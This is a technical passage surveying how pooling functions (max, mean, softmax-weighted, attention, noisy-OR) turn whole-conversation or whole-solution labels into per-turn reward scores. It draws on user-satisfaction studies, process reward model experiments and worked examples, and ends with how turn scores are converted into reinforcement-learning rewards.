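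They represent the reasoning at any moment as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and arrows show which nodes follow from which. When the model retracts a conclusion, its node is deleted. The state is bad if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes it depends on. Only deleting nodes can make a bad state good.

A developer would score a step by converting the text so far into its graph, writing the graph out as an argument without the abandoned parts, and giving that argument to the process reward model. A rise in the score from one step to the next means the new step introduced an error, and a fall means it repaired one. In the budget example, the score would rise by 0.85 at the second turn, where the mistake occurs, and fall by 0.85 at the correction.

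Training on conversation labels in this way would require the bag to be the final, cleaned-up conversation and the instances to be its prefixes. The one-bad-turn rule then holds again for mistakes. The student's 5-star conversation no longer contains the wrong total, so the good label can't lower that total's score. Using the state after each original turn would not work, because the state after the second turn is bad even though the conversation ended well.

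Jia and colleagues propose this idea but did not test it. They trained their model only on reasoning without backtracking. The proposal also leaves out several things that matter in dialogue.

Cleaning the conversation ignores that a detour lowers the rating. The cleaned 3-star conversation looks the same as one in which the assistant never made the mistake, so no remaining turn explains the two missing stars. A max-pooling model would have to give a bad score to a turn that was fine.

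It also assumes that retracting an error in the text reverses the error's effects in the world. If the student had already emailed the wrong price to 30 people, deleting it from the transcript would not undo the damage.

Missing answers are another gap. A conversation of six clarifying questions contains no false statement, so its final state counts as good. A developer could add unanswered requests to the graph as another kind of error, but then every conversation would start in a bad state and the aim would be to leave it. A ban on bad turns can't express that aim, because it concerns what the assistant eventually achieves.

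Finally, a person or a model has to decide what the assistant has retracted. This can be hard in dialogue, where a correction may be partial or the user may change the plan without saying so. If the cleaning step misses a correction, the corrected mistake still counts as a bad turn. The step may also delete a mistake that was never corrected, and then the conversation's bad label lowers the rewards of turns that were fine.

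### How users' ratings relate to single turns

Under the one-bad-turn rule, a bad turn never occurs in a good conversation. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, collected data that can test this rule. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five crowd workers read each conversation, judged three of the recommender's replies and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

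Among the irrelevant replies, 43% belonged to conversations that workers found satisfactory, compared with 96% of the relevant ones. An irrelevant reply therefore made satisfaction much less likely but often did not prevent it. Delay mattered even less, since 64% of conversations without a suitable suggestion in the first three exchanges were still satisfactory. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected ratings more than earlier turns did. One worker explained a rating by writing that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". This fits the laptop example, where one good turn was enough.

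The study was small, and only six of the 40 conversations were clearly unsatisfactory. The raters were also onlookers who had not wanted a film themselves, so they may have been more forgiving of delays than someone who had to sit through them.

*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,129 conversations with Amazon's Alexa about tasks such as booking tickets and playing music. Experts rated each of the 20,167 turns from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and the users themselves rated each conversation on a similar scale. The paper illustrates the problem with two short conversations.

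| Conversation | Turn ratings | Mean | Lowest | Last | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a cab | 5, 5, 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Booking a restaurant | 5, 2, 4, 4, 2, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The means are almost equal, but the users' ratings are three points apart. In the first conversation, the user asked Alexa to cancel a cab, and it confirmed the booking and charged $50. That one bad turn spoiled the conversation, as the rule predicts. In the second, Alexa turned down one restaurant and found no table at another, yet the user gave a 4. The last turn's rating matches the user's in both conversations, but the last turn in the restaurant conversation was only the command "Stop", so the match is probably a coincidence. The researchers picked both conversations to illustrate a point, and the restaurant conversation did not come from a live system.

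The result of the larger test is less clear. Earlier, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) predicted users' ratings from the average of the estimated turn ratings, along with features of the last turn and the whole conversation. On the new data, a model of this type had a correlation of 0.63 with users' ratings, compared with 0.60 without the average. Bodigutla and colleagues replaced the average with learned attention weights and reached 0.70.

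That gain is weak evidence for unequal weights. The margins of error were about ±0.06, and the new model was also a different kind of network that read the whole conversation. Its weights were almost equal. In one twelve-turn conversation, they ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, where equal weights would be 0.083. The network gave bad turns slightly more weight than good ones, but most of its improvement probably came from something other than this difference in weights.

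### Customer service on Taobao

Song, Bing and colleagues (2019) compare pooling rules more directly in *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning*. They trained on conversations between customers and human staff on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. One dataset had 10,000 conversations about clothes and the other had 3,540 about makeup, with about 26 messages in each conversation. Customers gave 1 to 5 stars at the end, which the researchers grouped into unsatisfied (1–2), met (3) and satisfied (4–5).

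Their network estimates whether each customer message is negative, neutral or positive, using the staff's nearby messages as context. It then uses learned attention weights to combine these estimates into a prediction for the whole conversation. The star ratings were the only training labels. The table compares this method with simpler ones, and the first row shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common group.

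| Prediction based on | Accuracy, clothes | Accuracy, makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rating group | 64% | 33% |
| Customer's opening sentiment | 48.7% | 43.0% |
| Most common sentiment | 63.3% | 38.7% |
| Mean of the message estimates | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| Attention-weighted average | 78.3% | 78.5% |

Averaging did poorly on clothes, where it was only three points better than always guessing "met". The sentiment labels that the researchers added for testing suggest that neutral messages diluted the negative ones. Even in unsatisfied conversations about clothes, 44% of the customers' messages were negative and 51% were neutral. On makeup, where the three groups were equally common, averaging was only seven points behind attention.

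The same labels count against the one-bad-turn rule. In conversations with 3 stars, about 9% of customer messages were negative in both datasets, so some complaints did not lead to a bad rating. But in satisfied conversations, fewer than 1% were negative. A single complaint may be good evidence that the customer won't give a high rating, but much weaker evidence that they will give a low one. Song and colleagues did not test the maximum or the minimum, which would have shown how well each rule holds.

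The opening sentiment was a poor guide because customers' feelings changed with the service they got. In one conversation the researchers examined, the network gave the highest attention weights to the last message and two angry messages in the middle. But the network reads messages in order and carries information forward, so the last message's high weight may partly reflect the messages before it.

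Better predictions for whole conversations did not produce reliable scores for individual messages. The network classified 82.4% of messages correctly for clothes and 64.7% for makeup, while labeling every message neutral would have been right about 79% and 72% of the time. The scores also describe how customers felt, but a reward model must identify which staff replies made them feel that way. A customer's angriest message often comes after the reply that caused the anger, sometimes long after.

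Another way to choose the weights is to model when people stop. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) studied conversations in which 51 users searched for information with help from 25 people imitating an AI system. Their method models a user's decision to continue or end the conversation, and uses that model to combine the turn ratings into a prediction of satisfaction with the whole session. It significantly outperformed the baselines when outside annotators had rated the turns. Modeling when people stop suits helpfulness because users may stop when they have what they need or when they give up, and these endings should get opposite labels.

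### Worst moments, endings and effort

According to the peak–end rule in psychology, people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. Laws of UX's *Peak–End Rule* traces the idea to a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain.

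As a pooling function, the rule could be

P = ½ × max(p_1, …, p_T) + ½ × p_T

This gives 0.90 for the version of the budget conversation with the uncorrected mistake and 0.48 for both corrected versions. The corrected versions get the same score because the rule doesn't account for how long a bad experience lasts. The student's 3 stars for the late correction would contradict the rule.

The formula sends half the gradient to the highest-scoring turn and half to the last one. A bad label therefore always raises the last turn's score, even if the assistant only said goodbye in that turn. This makes the formula a bad way to decide which turn was at fault, though it may describe how people remember a conversation.

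Direct tests in conversations are scarce, and the related evidence supports order effects in general more than the peak–end rule. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites older psychology research in which both early items (primacy) and the latest ones (recency) shaped judgements. Recency was stronger when people judged immediately. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile phone users, also says that such effects weaken if people give their evaluation much later. A rating at the end of a chat may therefore depend more on the ending than one from a survey the next day.

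*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that early and late messages contributed most to people's ratings of their own happiness after talking to a chatbot (primacy and recency effects). The researchers compared the sentiment of each message a participant wrote with that of the participant's first response to the topic, then estimated how much each difference contributed to the final rating. However, happiness is not the same as helpfulness, and the analysis used the participants' messages instead of the chatbot's replies.

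In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) varied when a chatbot broke down. Participants completed three tasks with it, and the breakdown came in the first, second or third task, or not at all. Its position markedly affected overall trust, but participants' emotions and their trust in the chatbot for a given task recovered after a later task succeeded. This is good experimental evidence that a later success can offset an earlier failure, which the one-bad-turn rule doesn't allow. However, the study measured trust and emotion, so participants might still have marked the failure down if asked to rate the conversation.

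User effort also affects ratings, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the reason for the effort. In *MemUse* (2026), a study of long-term conversations with an AI that remembers earlier sessions, longer user messages went with lower satisfaction in sessions where users referred back to earlier topics. The paper attributes this to users having to make up for what the system forgot. Yet satisfaction was slightly higher in sessions where users supplied the information again than in those where the system brought up a memory unprompted, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). A pooling function that lowered the score for every extra turn would penalize a long, absorbing conversation as heavily as a frustrating one of the same length.

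Users also differ in how well they tolerate mistakes. Siro and de Rijke (2024) criticize methods that predict overall satisfaction from turn ratings for assuming that all users perceive satisfaction in the same way. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) accounts for such differences by giving its automatic judge a profile of the user. The judge first checks whether a reply meets that user's minimum standard, and only then whether it is excellent. If one user forgives an early mistake and another doesn't, they can honestly give the same conversation different labels. A reward model trained without information about who gave each rating can learn only an average of the two.

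### Giving the reward model a memory

A correction is valuable only if there is something to correct, so its reward must depend on what happened earlier. Early and colleagues designed their reward models for this kind of dependence. They mention the peak–end rule as one reason human ratings may not be a simple sum of independent judgements.

Their models keep a hidden state, a short list of numbers that summarizes the past. At each step t, the model updates the state from the new input x_t and then uses both to compute a reward:

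h_t = δ(h_(t−1), x_t)

r_t = f(x_t, h_t)

The network learns both functions, δ and f, from labels on whole runs. The predicted label is still the sum of the rewards, and high numbers are good.

This can represent all three versions of the budget conversation. Suppose a conversation starts with 5 stars and the mistake gets a reward of −4. If nobody corrects it, the total is 1. A correction in the next turn gets +4 and brings the total back to 5, while a correction after five more turns gets only +2, for a total of 3. The hidden state has to record that a mistake is uncorrected and how long ago it happened. The model doesn't have to predict at the second turn whether a correction will follow, because the later reward offsets the earlier penalty. Max pooling doesn't allow this offset, so adding memory to a max-pooling model would not be enough.

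Early and colleagues tested the models on five simulated control tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a plane and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but the reward also depends on something its position doesn't reveal:

- **Timer:** the zone costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the zone moves from side to side.
- **Key:** the zone pays only if the agent has already fetched a key.
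- **Charger:** the zone pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging area.

In the fifth task, a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, and then take off and hover.

The table shows the average squared errors on the key task.

| Model | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, sums step rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, pools embeddings | 0.360 | 0.010 |
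| Memory, sums step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory and direct access to the current step, sums step rewards | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model without memory could not predict the total, because reaching the treasure was sometimes worth a lot and sometimes nothing. The model that pools embeddings predicted the total best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. So memory helped find the right steps only when the model also computed a reward for each step during training.

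The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave the agents access to the hidden state. Among these agents, those that used the model in the last row did best. On the timer and spacecraft tasks, they even outperformed agents trained on the true rewards and the true hidden information. The model was also robust to wrong labels. With one exception, it did better than the memoryless model with correct labels until the researchers swapped at least 30% of its labels.

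All these labels came from formulas, and the hidden information was simple enough to fit in the researchers' two-number hidden state. Human ratings of conversations are noisier, and the relevant history is harder to summarize.

A flexible memory can also fit the same ratings in more than one way. In the budget example, the model could give the mistake a reward of 0 and subtract 4 stars in the eighth turn if the total is still wrong, or 2 stars if the assistant corrects it only then. The three conversations would have the same totals as before, but the mistake would carry no penalty. Ratings of conversations that ended right after the mistake would help rule this out, as long as users had noticed it by then. Otherwise, the developer needs some labels for single turns.

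## Comparing the rules when the true one is known

Researchers cannot tell from whole-conversation labels which pooling function gives the right turn scores, because very different scores can fit the same labels. To compare pooling functions, they can use data in which every item already has a label. They combine the item labels into one label per bag by a known rule, train a model with each pooling function on only the bag labels, and compare its scores with the item labels. The main experiments of this kind used sound recordings, mathematical solutions and short texts, not conversations with an assistant.

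### Accurate about conversations, wrong about turns

If a max-pooling model swapped the scores of the dangerous third turn and the harmless fourth turn in the running example, its prediction and its loss would not change. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) adds a more general reason why the best model for bags may not be the best for instances: bags differ in size. A two-turn conversation and a hundred-turn one count equally towards conversation accuracy, but the longer one has fifty times as many turns to get right.

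*Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* examined how closely the two kinds of accuracy are correlated. According to a survey by Carbonneau and colleagues, the correlation was fairly weak, and on some datasets the most accurate method for bags was average or even the worst for instances.

The process reward models that Jia and colleagues compared show the same pattern in mathematics. The table lists how well each model located the first error in a solution and how often it picked a correct solution from several candidates. The second task only requires judging each solution as a whole.

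| Method | Locating first errors, F1 | Picking a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted sum | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |

SCAN and MathShepherd were the worst at locating errors but came second and third at picking solutions. Some of the difference between the two rankings may come from how the models scored candidate solutions, since three multiplied the step scores and the other three took the lowest. Still, ranking the models by how well they judged whole solutions would have put SCAN and MathShepherd above PQM, which was better at locating errors.

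A model can fit the training bags almost perfectly with a rule that is the reverse of the true one. In one artificial test, where a positive bag had to contain two kinds of item, Raff and Holt trained a graph-based network that reached an AUC of 0.995 on the training bags. Its AUC was 0.000 on test bags that followed the same rule but contained different numbers of each item. After three such tests, they concluded that only one of the post-2016 deep-learning methods they tried appeared to respect the standard multiple-instance assumption.

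Carbonneau and colleagues also compared 16 older methods, most of them not neural networks, in their own experiments. On 58 problems with known instance labels, drawn from photographs, birdsong and newsgroup posts, the two best methods for labelling instances both began by copying each bag's label to every instance in it. One trained a model on those labels once, while the other used the trained model to relabel the instances and retrained it until the labels stopped changing. Methods that maximized accuracy on bags did worse at this.

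The mix of data probably explains why this seems to contradict the grooming experiment by An and colleagues, where copied labels produced almost nothing but false alarms. If a greeting occurs equally often in good and bad conversations, copying labels it bad half the time, while a truly bad turn is labeled bad every time, so the model can still rank the two correctly. In the grooming data, the bad conversations were so long that most small talk carried a "risky" label. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that methods based on copying often ranked items well but set the cut-off between good and bad in the wrong place.

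Their experiment with images of letters shows that methods that maximize accuracy on bags can miss positive instances. Any of three letters made a bag positive, so a method that recognized one of them could classify the bag correctly and ignore the other two. As the share of positive instances in each positive bag grew, some of these methods got no better at finding those instances, although their accuracy on bags kept up with that of the other methods.

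### Fitting an average to a one-bad-turn label

Even a model that can tell good turns from bad ones perfectly will give them the wrong scores if its pooling function does not match the label. Suppose a conversation has five turns, each turn has an independent 10% chance of being bad, and one bad turn makes the conversation bad. The model gives every good turn the score u and every bad turn the score v. If k turns are bad, mean pooling predicts

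P = u + k(v − u)/5

This is a straight line in k. A least-squares fit minimizes the average of (Y − P)² over u and v, and the slope of the best line is the covariance of k and Y divided by the variance of k.

Y is 1 whenever k is at least 1, so kY always equals k. The covariance is therefore

E[kY] − E[k]E[Y] = E[k](1 − E[Y]) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵

because a conversation is good only if all five turns are, which has a probability of 0.9⁵. The variance of k is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.5 × 0.9. Dividing gives

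slope = 0.9⁴ = 0.656

Each bad turn adds 0.656 to the prediction, which is the probability that the other four turns are all good. The turn decides the label in that case and has no effect otherwise, so its average effect is 0.656.

With twenty turns, the same calculation gives 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. The turn is as bad as before, but the conversation is more likely to contain other bad turns.

| | Five turns | Twenty turns |
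|---|---|---|
| Conversations labelled bad | 41% | 88% |
| Added by each bad turn | 0.656 | 0.135 |
| Prediction with no bad turn | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Prediction with one bad turn | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Both models classify every conversation correctly at a cut-off of 0.65, but one assigns a bad turn almost five times as much harm as the other does.

Training one model on equal numbers of five-turn and twenty-turn conversations doesn't help. A bad turn adds 0.63 to the prediction for a five-turn conversation and 0.16 for a twenty-turn one, and any cut-off between 0.33 and 0.48 still classifies every conversation correctly.

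The turn scores are also strange. A bad turn needs a score of about 3.4 to add 0.656 to an average over five turns, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If the developer keeps the scores between 0 and 1, the best fit gives bad turns a score of 1 and good turns 0.29 in five-turn conversations. In twenty-turn conversations, good turns score 0.85. Their scores have to be this high to fit the large share of long conversations that are bad, and mean pooling raised the scores of good turns in the earlier examples too. The conversations still rank perfectly, because P rises with every bad turn.

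Max pooling fits these labels with no error at either length, by scoring bad turns 1 and good turns 0.

### Fitting a maximum to a three-bad-turn label

Now suppose users tolerate one or two bad turns, so a conversation is bad only if at least three of its five turns are bad. Each turn has an independent 30% chance of being bad. Max pooling predicts v if any turn is bad and u otherwise, so it makes the same prediction for a conversation with one bad turn as for one with five.

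The best single prediction for a group of conversations is the share of them that are bad, whether the developer uses least squares or cross-entropy. With no bad turns, that share is 0, so u = 0. Otherwise, it is

v = P(k ≥ 3) / P(k ≥ 1)

The two probabilities are

P(k ≥ 3) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

P(k ≥ 1) = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832

and 0.163/0.832 = 0.20. The model recognizes every bad turn but scores it 0.20, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it passes all of them as good.

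The score also depends on how common bad turns are. The same turn would score 0.02 if 10% of turns were bad and 0.52 if half were. An assistant that made fewer mistakes would therefore generate data in which each mistake looked less serious.

Accuracy barely reveals the problem. The model predicts "good" for every conversation and is right 84% of the time because 84% of the conversations are good. Its AUC of 0.60 shows the problem more clearly. Mean pooling, fitted by least squares without limits on the scores, classifies all these conversations correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, even though the true rule is a threshold and not an average. With a suitable cut-off, it also did as well as the maximum on the one-bad-turn labels. A developer who compared accuracy on conversations across both cases would pick the mean, even though its turn scores were badly distorted in the one-bad-turn case.

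In both cases the model at least ranks bad turns above good ones, because the examples assume it can already tell them apart. Real models have to learn the difference from the labels, and the choice of pooling function also affects how they learn it.

### Five rules on sound, 2018

The earlier figures for max, mean and softmax pooling on sounds come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues. They trained the same network with five pooling functions on about 50,000 ten-second clips and tested it on 488 clips in which people had marked when each sound occurred. The table adds attention pooling and a stricter measure, the error rate, which is the total number of missed, false and confused detections divided by the number of one-second segments containing a target sound.

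| Pooling function | Naming sounds in a clip, F1 | Locating sounds, F1 | Locating sounds, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3% | 35.4% | 84.7% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 41.3% | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 43.7% | 84.3% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 42.8% | 100.6% |
| Attention | 49.2% | 40.1% | 102.5% |

A network that never detected anything would have an error rate of 100%. The mean, exponential softmax and attention networks had higher error rates than that when locating sounds, though all three were better than max pooling at identifying which sounds were in a clip.

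Attention pooling's false detections fit what its gradients suggest. The clip that misled the mean-pooling network, which has a bicycle and no bus, also misled the attention network. Attention put most of its weight on a moment where the bus scores were low, so the false bus scores elsewhere were not penalized.

The researchers then trained a larger network on more than two million clips with 527 kinds of sound and tested it on the same 488 clips. Every error rate fell, and their order stayed the same, from 78.9% for linear softmax to 101.8% for the mean. But on F1 for locating sounds, the mean now came first with 46.8% and linear softmax was fourth with 45.4%. Which rule looks best depends on how heavily the measure counts false alarms. A developer scoring turns also has to decide how heavily to count them, because missing a harmful turn and penalizing a harmless one affect a policy differently.

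Wang and colleagues recommended linear softmax. They also thought attention might still work if it were required to always give higher-scoring frames larger weights, as the softmax-weighted sum does.

### Hidden errors in mathematical solutions

Of these experiments, Jia and colleagues' comes closest to a dialogue reward model that reads prefixes. They started from PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. They labelled a solution bad if it contained any error, so the one-bad-step rule is true by construction. They then discarded the marks and kept 30,000 solutions, half of them bad.

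They trained a four-billion-parameter language model on these labels with the softmax-weighted sum and with four alternatives: the mean of the step scores, the mean of the embeddings, attention over embeddings, and conjunctive attention. For comparison, they trained a model on the hidden step labels. On four other sets of problems, the softmax-weighted sum at a temperature of 0.2 located first errors better than all four alternatives, with an average F1 of 64.3, and came close to the model trained on step labels.

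The result supports building the true rule into the pooling function, but the comparison was not quite even because only the softmax-weighted sum had a temperature to adjust. Temperatures above and below 0.2 did worse.

The paper's formula for conjunctive attention is also odd, because it divides the weighted sum by the number of steps although the weights already add up to 1. The prediction for a ten-step solution could then never exceed 0.1, so the bag loss for a bad one could never fall below 2.3. If the code follows the formula, the experiment provides little evidence about conjunctive attention as Jang and Kwon define it.

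The earlier test with misleading labels used the same training set. In the full results, average F1 did not fall steadily as the share of misleading labels grew.

| Correct solutions replaced | Average F1 | F1 on school-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.31 | 78.08 |
| 5% | 62.43 | 72.77 |
| 10% | 62.42 | 76.42 |
| 15% | 62.81 | 74.61 |
| 20% | 61.95 | 73.81 |

Most of the loss appears at 5%, and on school-level problems 5% did more damage than 20%. Some of this variation must be chance, so a difference of a point or two between pooling functions on these problems is weak evidence that one is better. The test also covers only bad solutions labeled as good, so it doesn't show how much harm the opposite mistake, which users also make, would do.

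Jia and colleagues also ran a test beyond mathematics, on written reasoning about questions in 14 fields such as physics, law and psychology. They used 67,337 examples for training and 8,360 for testing, and again derived each example's label from its step labels, then hid the step labels. The softmax-weighted sum reached an F1 of 46.01, compared with 49.45 for a model trained on every step label.

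| Training labels | First error located in bad solutions | Good solutions passed as error-free | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 77.1% | 36.4% | 49.45 |
| Whole solution only | 75.6% | 33.1% | 46.01 |

Reaching 93% of full supervision is a success as a test of pooling. But neither model would be much good as a source of rewards, because both flagged an error in about two-thirds of the solutions that had none.

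Labels derived from step labels are also cleaner than those most developers can get. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues judged each solution only by its final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. The model trained that way averaged an F1 of 40.2 and located the first error in only 11.3% of the wrong solutions on Omni-MATH. The base model and training data also differed, so label quality explains only part of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3.

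### Choosing max, min or average by task

Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, didn't look for one best rule. They picked a pooling function for each of six datasets according to what its labels meant. Their bags are single texts, such as a passage, a summary or an answer, and the instances are sentences or steps. Their labels reverse the usual convention, so that 1 means good:

- A passage is relevant to a question if any sentence is, so they took the **maximum**.
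- A summary is faithful to its sources only if every sentence is, so they took the **minimum**. This is the one-bad-turn rule with the labels swapped, and it also fits mathematical solutions.
- For long answers to questions, they had only people's preferences between two answers, and assumed that an answer is as good as its **average** sentence.

The researchers started with pooling and added hints about each sentence, mainly how similar it was to the question or source text. Except for the preference data, they then worked out the most probable sentence labels that agreed with the label of the whole text, and retrained the model on those. The table gives the AUC for single sentences or steps, where 0.5 is chance.

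| Dataset | Rule | Every sentence labelled | Pooling alone | Full method | Share of the supervised lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA (passages) | Max | 0.734 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 80% |
| AquaMuSe (summaries) | Min | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 83% |
| WikiCatSum (summaries) | Min | 0.831 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 43% |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | Min | 0.652 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 61% |
| QA-Feedback (answers) | Average | 0.652 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 24% |

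On the sixth dataset, where relevance ran from 0 to 4, the average error was 0.283 with every sentence labelled, 0.304 with pooling alone and 0.293 with the full method.

Makhija and colleagues report that the method reaches up to 93% of the performance of full supervision with about a tenth of the labels. That percentage is a ratio of AUCs, and random guessing would reach 68% on the same dataset. The last column of the table shows the method's improvement over chance as a fraction of the improvement that sentence labels provide. This fraction ranges from a quarter to five-sixths.

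Much of the full method's performance came from the hints, and the labels of whole texts added almost nothing on either dataset. On WikiCatSum, an existing model that checks whether one text follows from another scored 0.639 with no training on these labels, while the full method scored 0.643. Pooling alone ranked sentences slightly worse than chance there, although it did somewhat better when the share of faithful summaries in the training data was different. On QA-Feedback, simple similarity to the source passage scored 0.535 and the full method scored 0.537.

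The mathematical data come from the same source that Jia and colleagues used, yet here even full supervision gives an AUC of only 0.652. The likely reason is that Makhija and colleagues gave their model, a small network on top of text embeddings, each step with the question but without the earlier steps. They acknowledge that this loses valuable context. No pooling function can restore that context, and without it a correct deduction from an earlier wrong line looks fine.

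They also compared the minimum with a product of the sentence scores, which is noisy-OR with the labels swapped. On WikiCatSum, with hints but no relabelling, the minimum scored 0.643 and the product 0.599. Without hints, both were below chance. This agrees with the results on speech and sound, but it comes from one dataset and the margin is small.

Their results again show that accuracy on whole texts can be misleading. On MultiSpanQA, a model trained on whole passages judged passages slightly better than one trained on labelled sentences (AUC 0.681 against 0.653), but it judged sentences much worse (0.583 against 0.729). The relevance data showed the same reversal. Scores varied a lot between training runs, so the small lead on passages may be chance. Even so, a developer who looked only at passage scores would have had no reason to prefer the model that was better at sentences.

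### Why preferences gave the weakest result

QA-Feedback matters most for assistants because reward models are usually trained on preferences between replies. Makhija and colleagues averaged the sentence scores in each of two answers, giving P₁ and P₂, and trained P₂/(P₁ + P₂) to match the probability that people preferred the second. This requires only that one average be higher than the other, so the model can raise the score of every sentence in the better answer, including the irrelevant ones.

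The hidden labels also covered something narrower than the preferences. They marked sentences as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, while a rater comparing two answers may care more about whether the facts are right, so even a perfect method for dividing up a preference would not recover these labels. Using the average was also a guess, because nobody knows how raters combined the sentences. In the summary and passage data, the researchers had made sure the rule held, for example by altering sentences in a faithful summary and then labeling the whole summary unfaithful.

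The researchers then trained language models on the resulting sentence rewards. In mathematics, 24.2% of final answers were correct, compared with 18.9% when training used one reward per solution. On QA-Feedback, the answers overlapped slightly more with reference answers (a ROUGE score of 43.2, compared with 42.8). But when Claude 3 Opus judged which answer was more relevant, it chose the model trained on plain preferences for 62.7% of the questions. This is a poor result because the sentence scores were meant to measure relevance, and it fits the scores' AUC of 0.537.

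### What carries over to dialogue

Each rule should err in the same direction on conversations. Max pooling misses bad items and mean pooling raises false alarms because of how each divides the gradient, which doesn't depend on whether the items are frames, steps or turns. The size of the errors will differ. A ten-second clip in the sound experiment had 100 frames. Jia and colleagues say their solutions usually had fewer than a few dozen steps, which is closer to the length of an ordinary conversation, and they doubt whether their results extend to bags of hundreds or thousands of items.

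Near-parity with step labels is less likely to carry over, because Jia and colleagues came within a few points of full supervision using labels that followed the one-bad-step rule exactly. Harm labels from careful raters with a clear prohibition may come close to following that rule, but star ratings will not. The preference data are a better guide to what to expect from star ratings.

Labelling some turns directly may also be a better use of the same budget. Makhija and colleagues trained models on a random fifth of the sentence labels, which for several datasets was not many more than one label per text.

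| Dataset | Sentence labels used | AUC | Whole-text labels used | AUC, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 9,400 | 0.658 | 5,000 | 0.687 |
| WikiCatSum | 42,000 | 0.773 | 45,000 | 0.643 |
| PRM800K | 133,000 | 0.592 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| QA-Feedback | 19,000 | 0.576 | 14,000 | 0.537 |

Sentence labels performed clearly better on WikiCatSum, better by a smaller margin on QA-Feedback, equally well in mathematics, and worse on MultiSpanQA even though there were more of them. The comparison doesn't account for the effort each label takes. A rater often has to read everything before a turn in a conversation to judge it, so labeling one isolated turn can take nearly as much effort as labeling the whole conversation. But a rater who has already read the conversation can label several of its turns with little extra effort.

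Dialogue researchers have mostly judged turn rewards indirectly. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, for example, relied on people's opinions of a trained model's replies, and those opinions also depend on the language model and the training method. Data like the Alexa conversations that Bodigutla and colleagues used allow a direct test, because they have ratings for every turn as well as for the whole conversation. A developer could build conversation labels from the turn ratings by the one-bad-turn rule, hide the turn ratings, and see how well each pooling function recovers them. Repeating the test with the users' own ratings of the same conversations would show how much worse the turn scores get when the true rule is unknown.

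## Turning turn scores into rewards for training

A turn score estimates how likely a turn is to be bad, whereas reinforcement learning tries to maximize turn rewards, usually summed over a whole conversation. The developer therefore has to convert high scores into low rewards, and the obvious conversions can be inconsistent with the pooling function that produced the scores.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model with max pooling and then uses −p_t as the reward for turn t. A twenty-turn conversation in which every turn scores 0.05 earns a total of −1.00. A second conversation, with one dangerous turn at 0.70 and nineteen turns at 0.01, earns −0.89. Reinforcement learning will favour the second conversation, even though max pooling gives it a harm score of 0.70 and the first a score of 0.05.

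Using 1 − p_t as the reward is worse, because every turn gets a positive reward. In the running example, where the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, the dangerous third turn adds 0.30 to the total, so the assistant would get a higher total by giving the dangerous advice than by leaving that turn out.

### Rewards that add up to the pooled score

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general solution. The reward for each step is the change that the step makes to the objective, whatever the objective is. As with changes in a predicted rating, the rewards add up to the final value, so standard reinforcement learning maximizes the right quantity. For a pooled harm score, with P_t calculated from the first t turns and P_0 = 0, the reward is

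r_t = P_(t−1) − P_t

Under **max pooling**, this is minus the rise in the running maximum. If m is the highest score before turn t, then

r_t = −max(0, p_t − m)

Under **noisy-OR**, it is simpler to work with the log-probability of a good conversation, which is already a sum over turns. The reward for each turn is

r_t = log(1 − p_t)

For low scores, log(1 − p_t) is almost the same as −p_t, so adding up raw scores is roughly right for noisy-OR as long as no turn has a very high score. At high scores, the log penalty is larger than the raw score. A turn at 0.70 gets a penalty of 1.20, and one at 0.99 gets 4.61.

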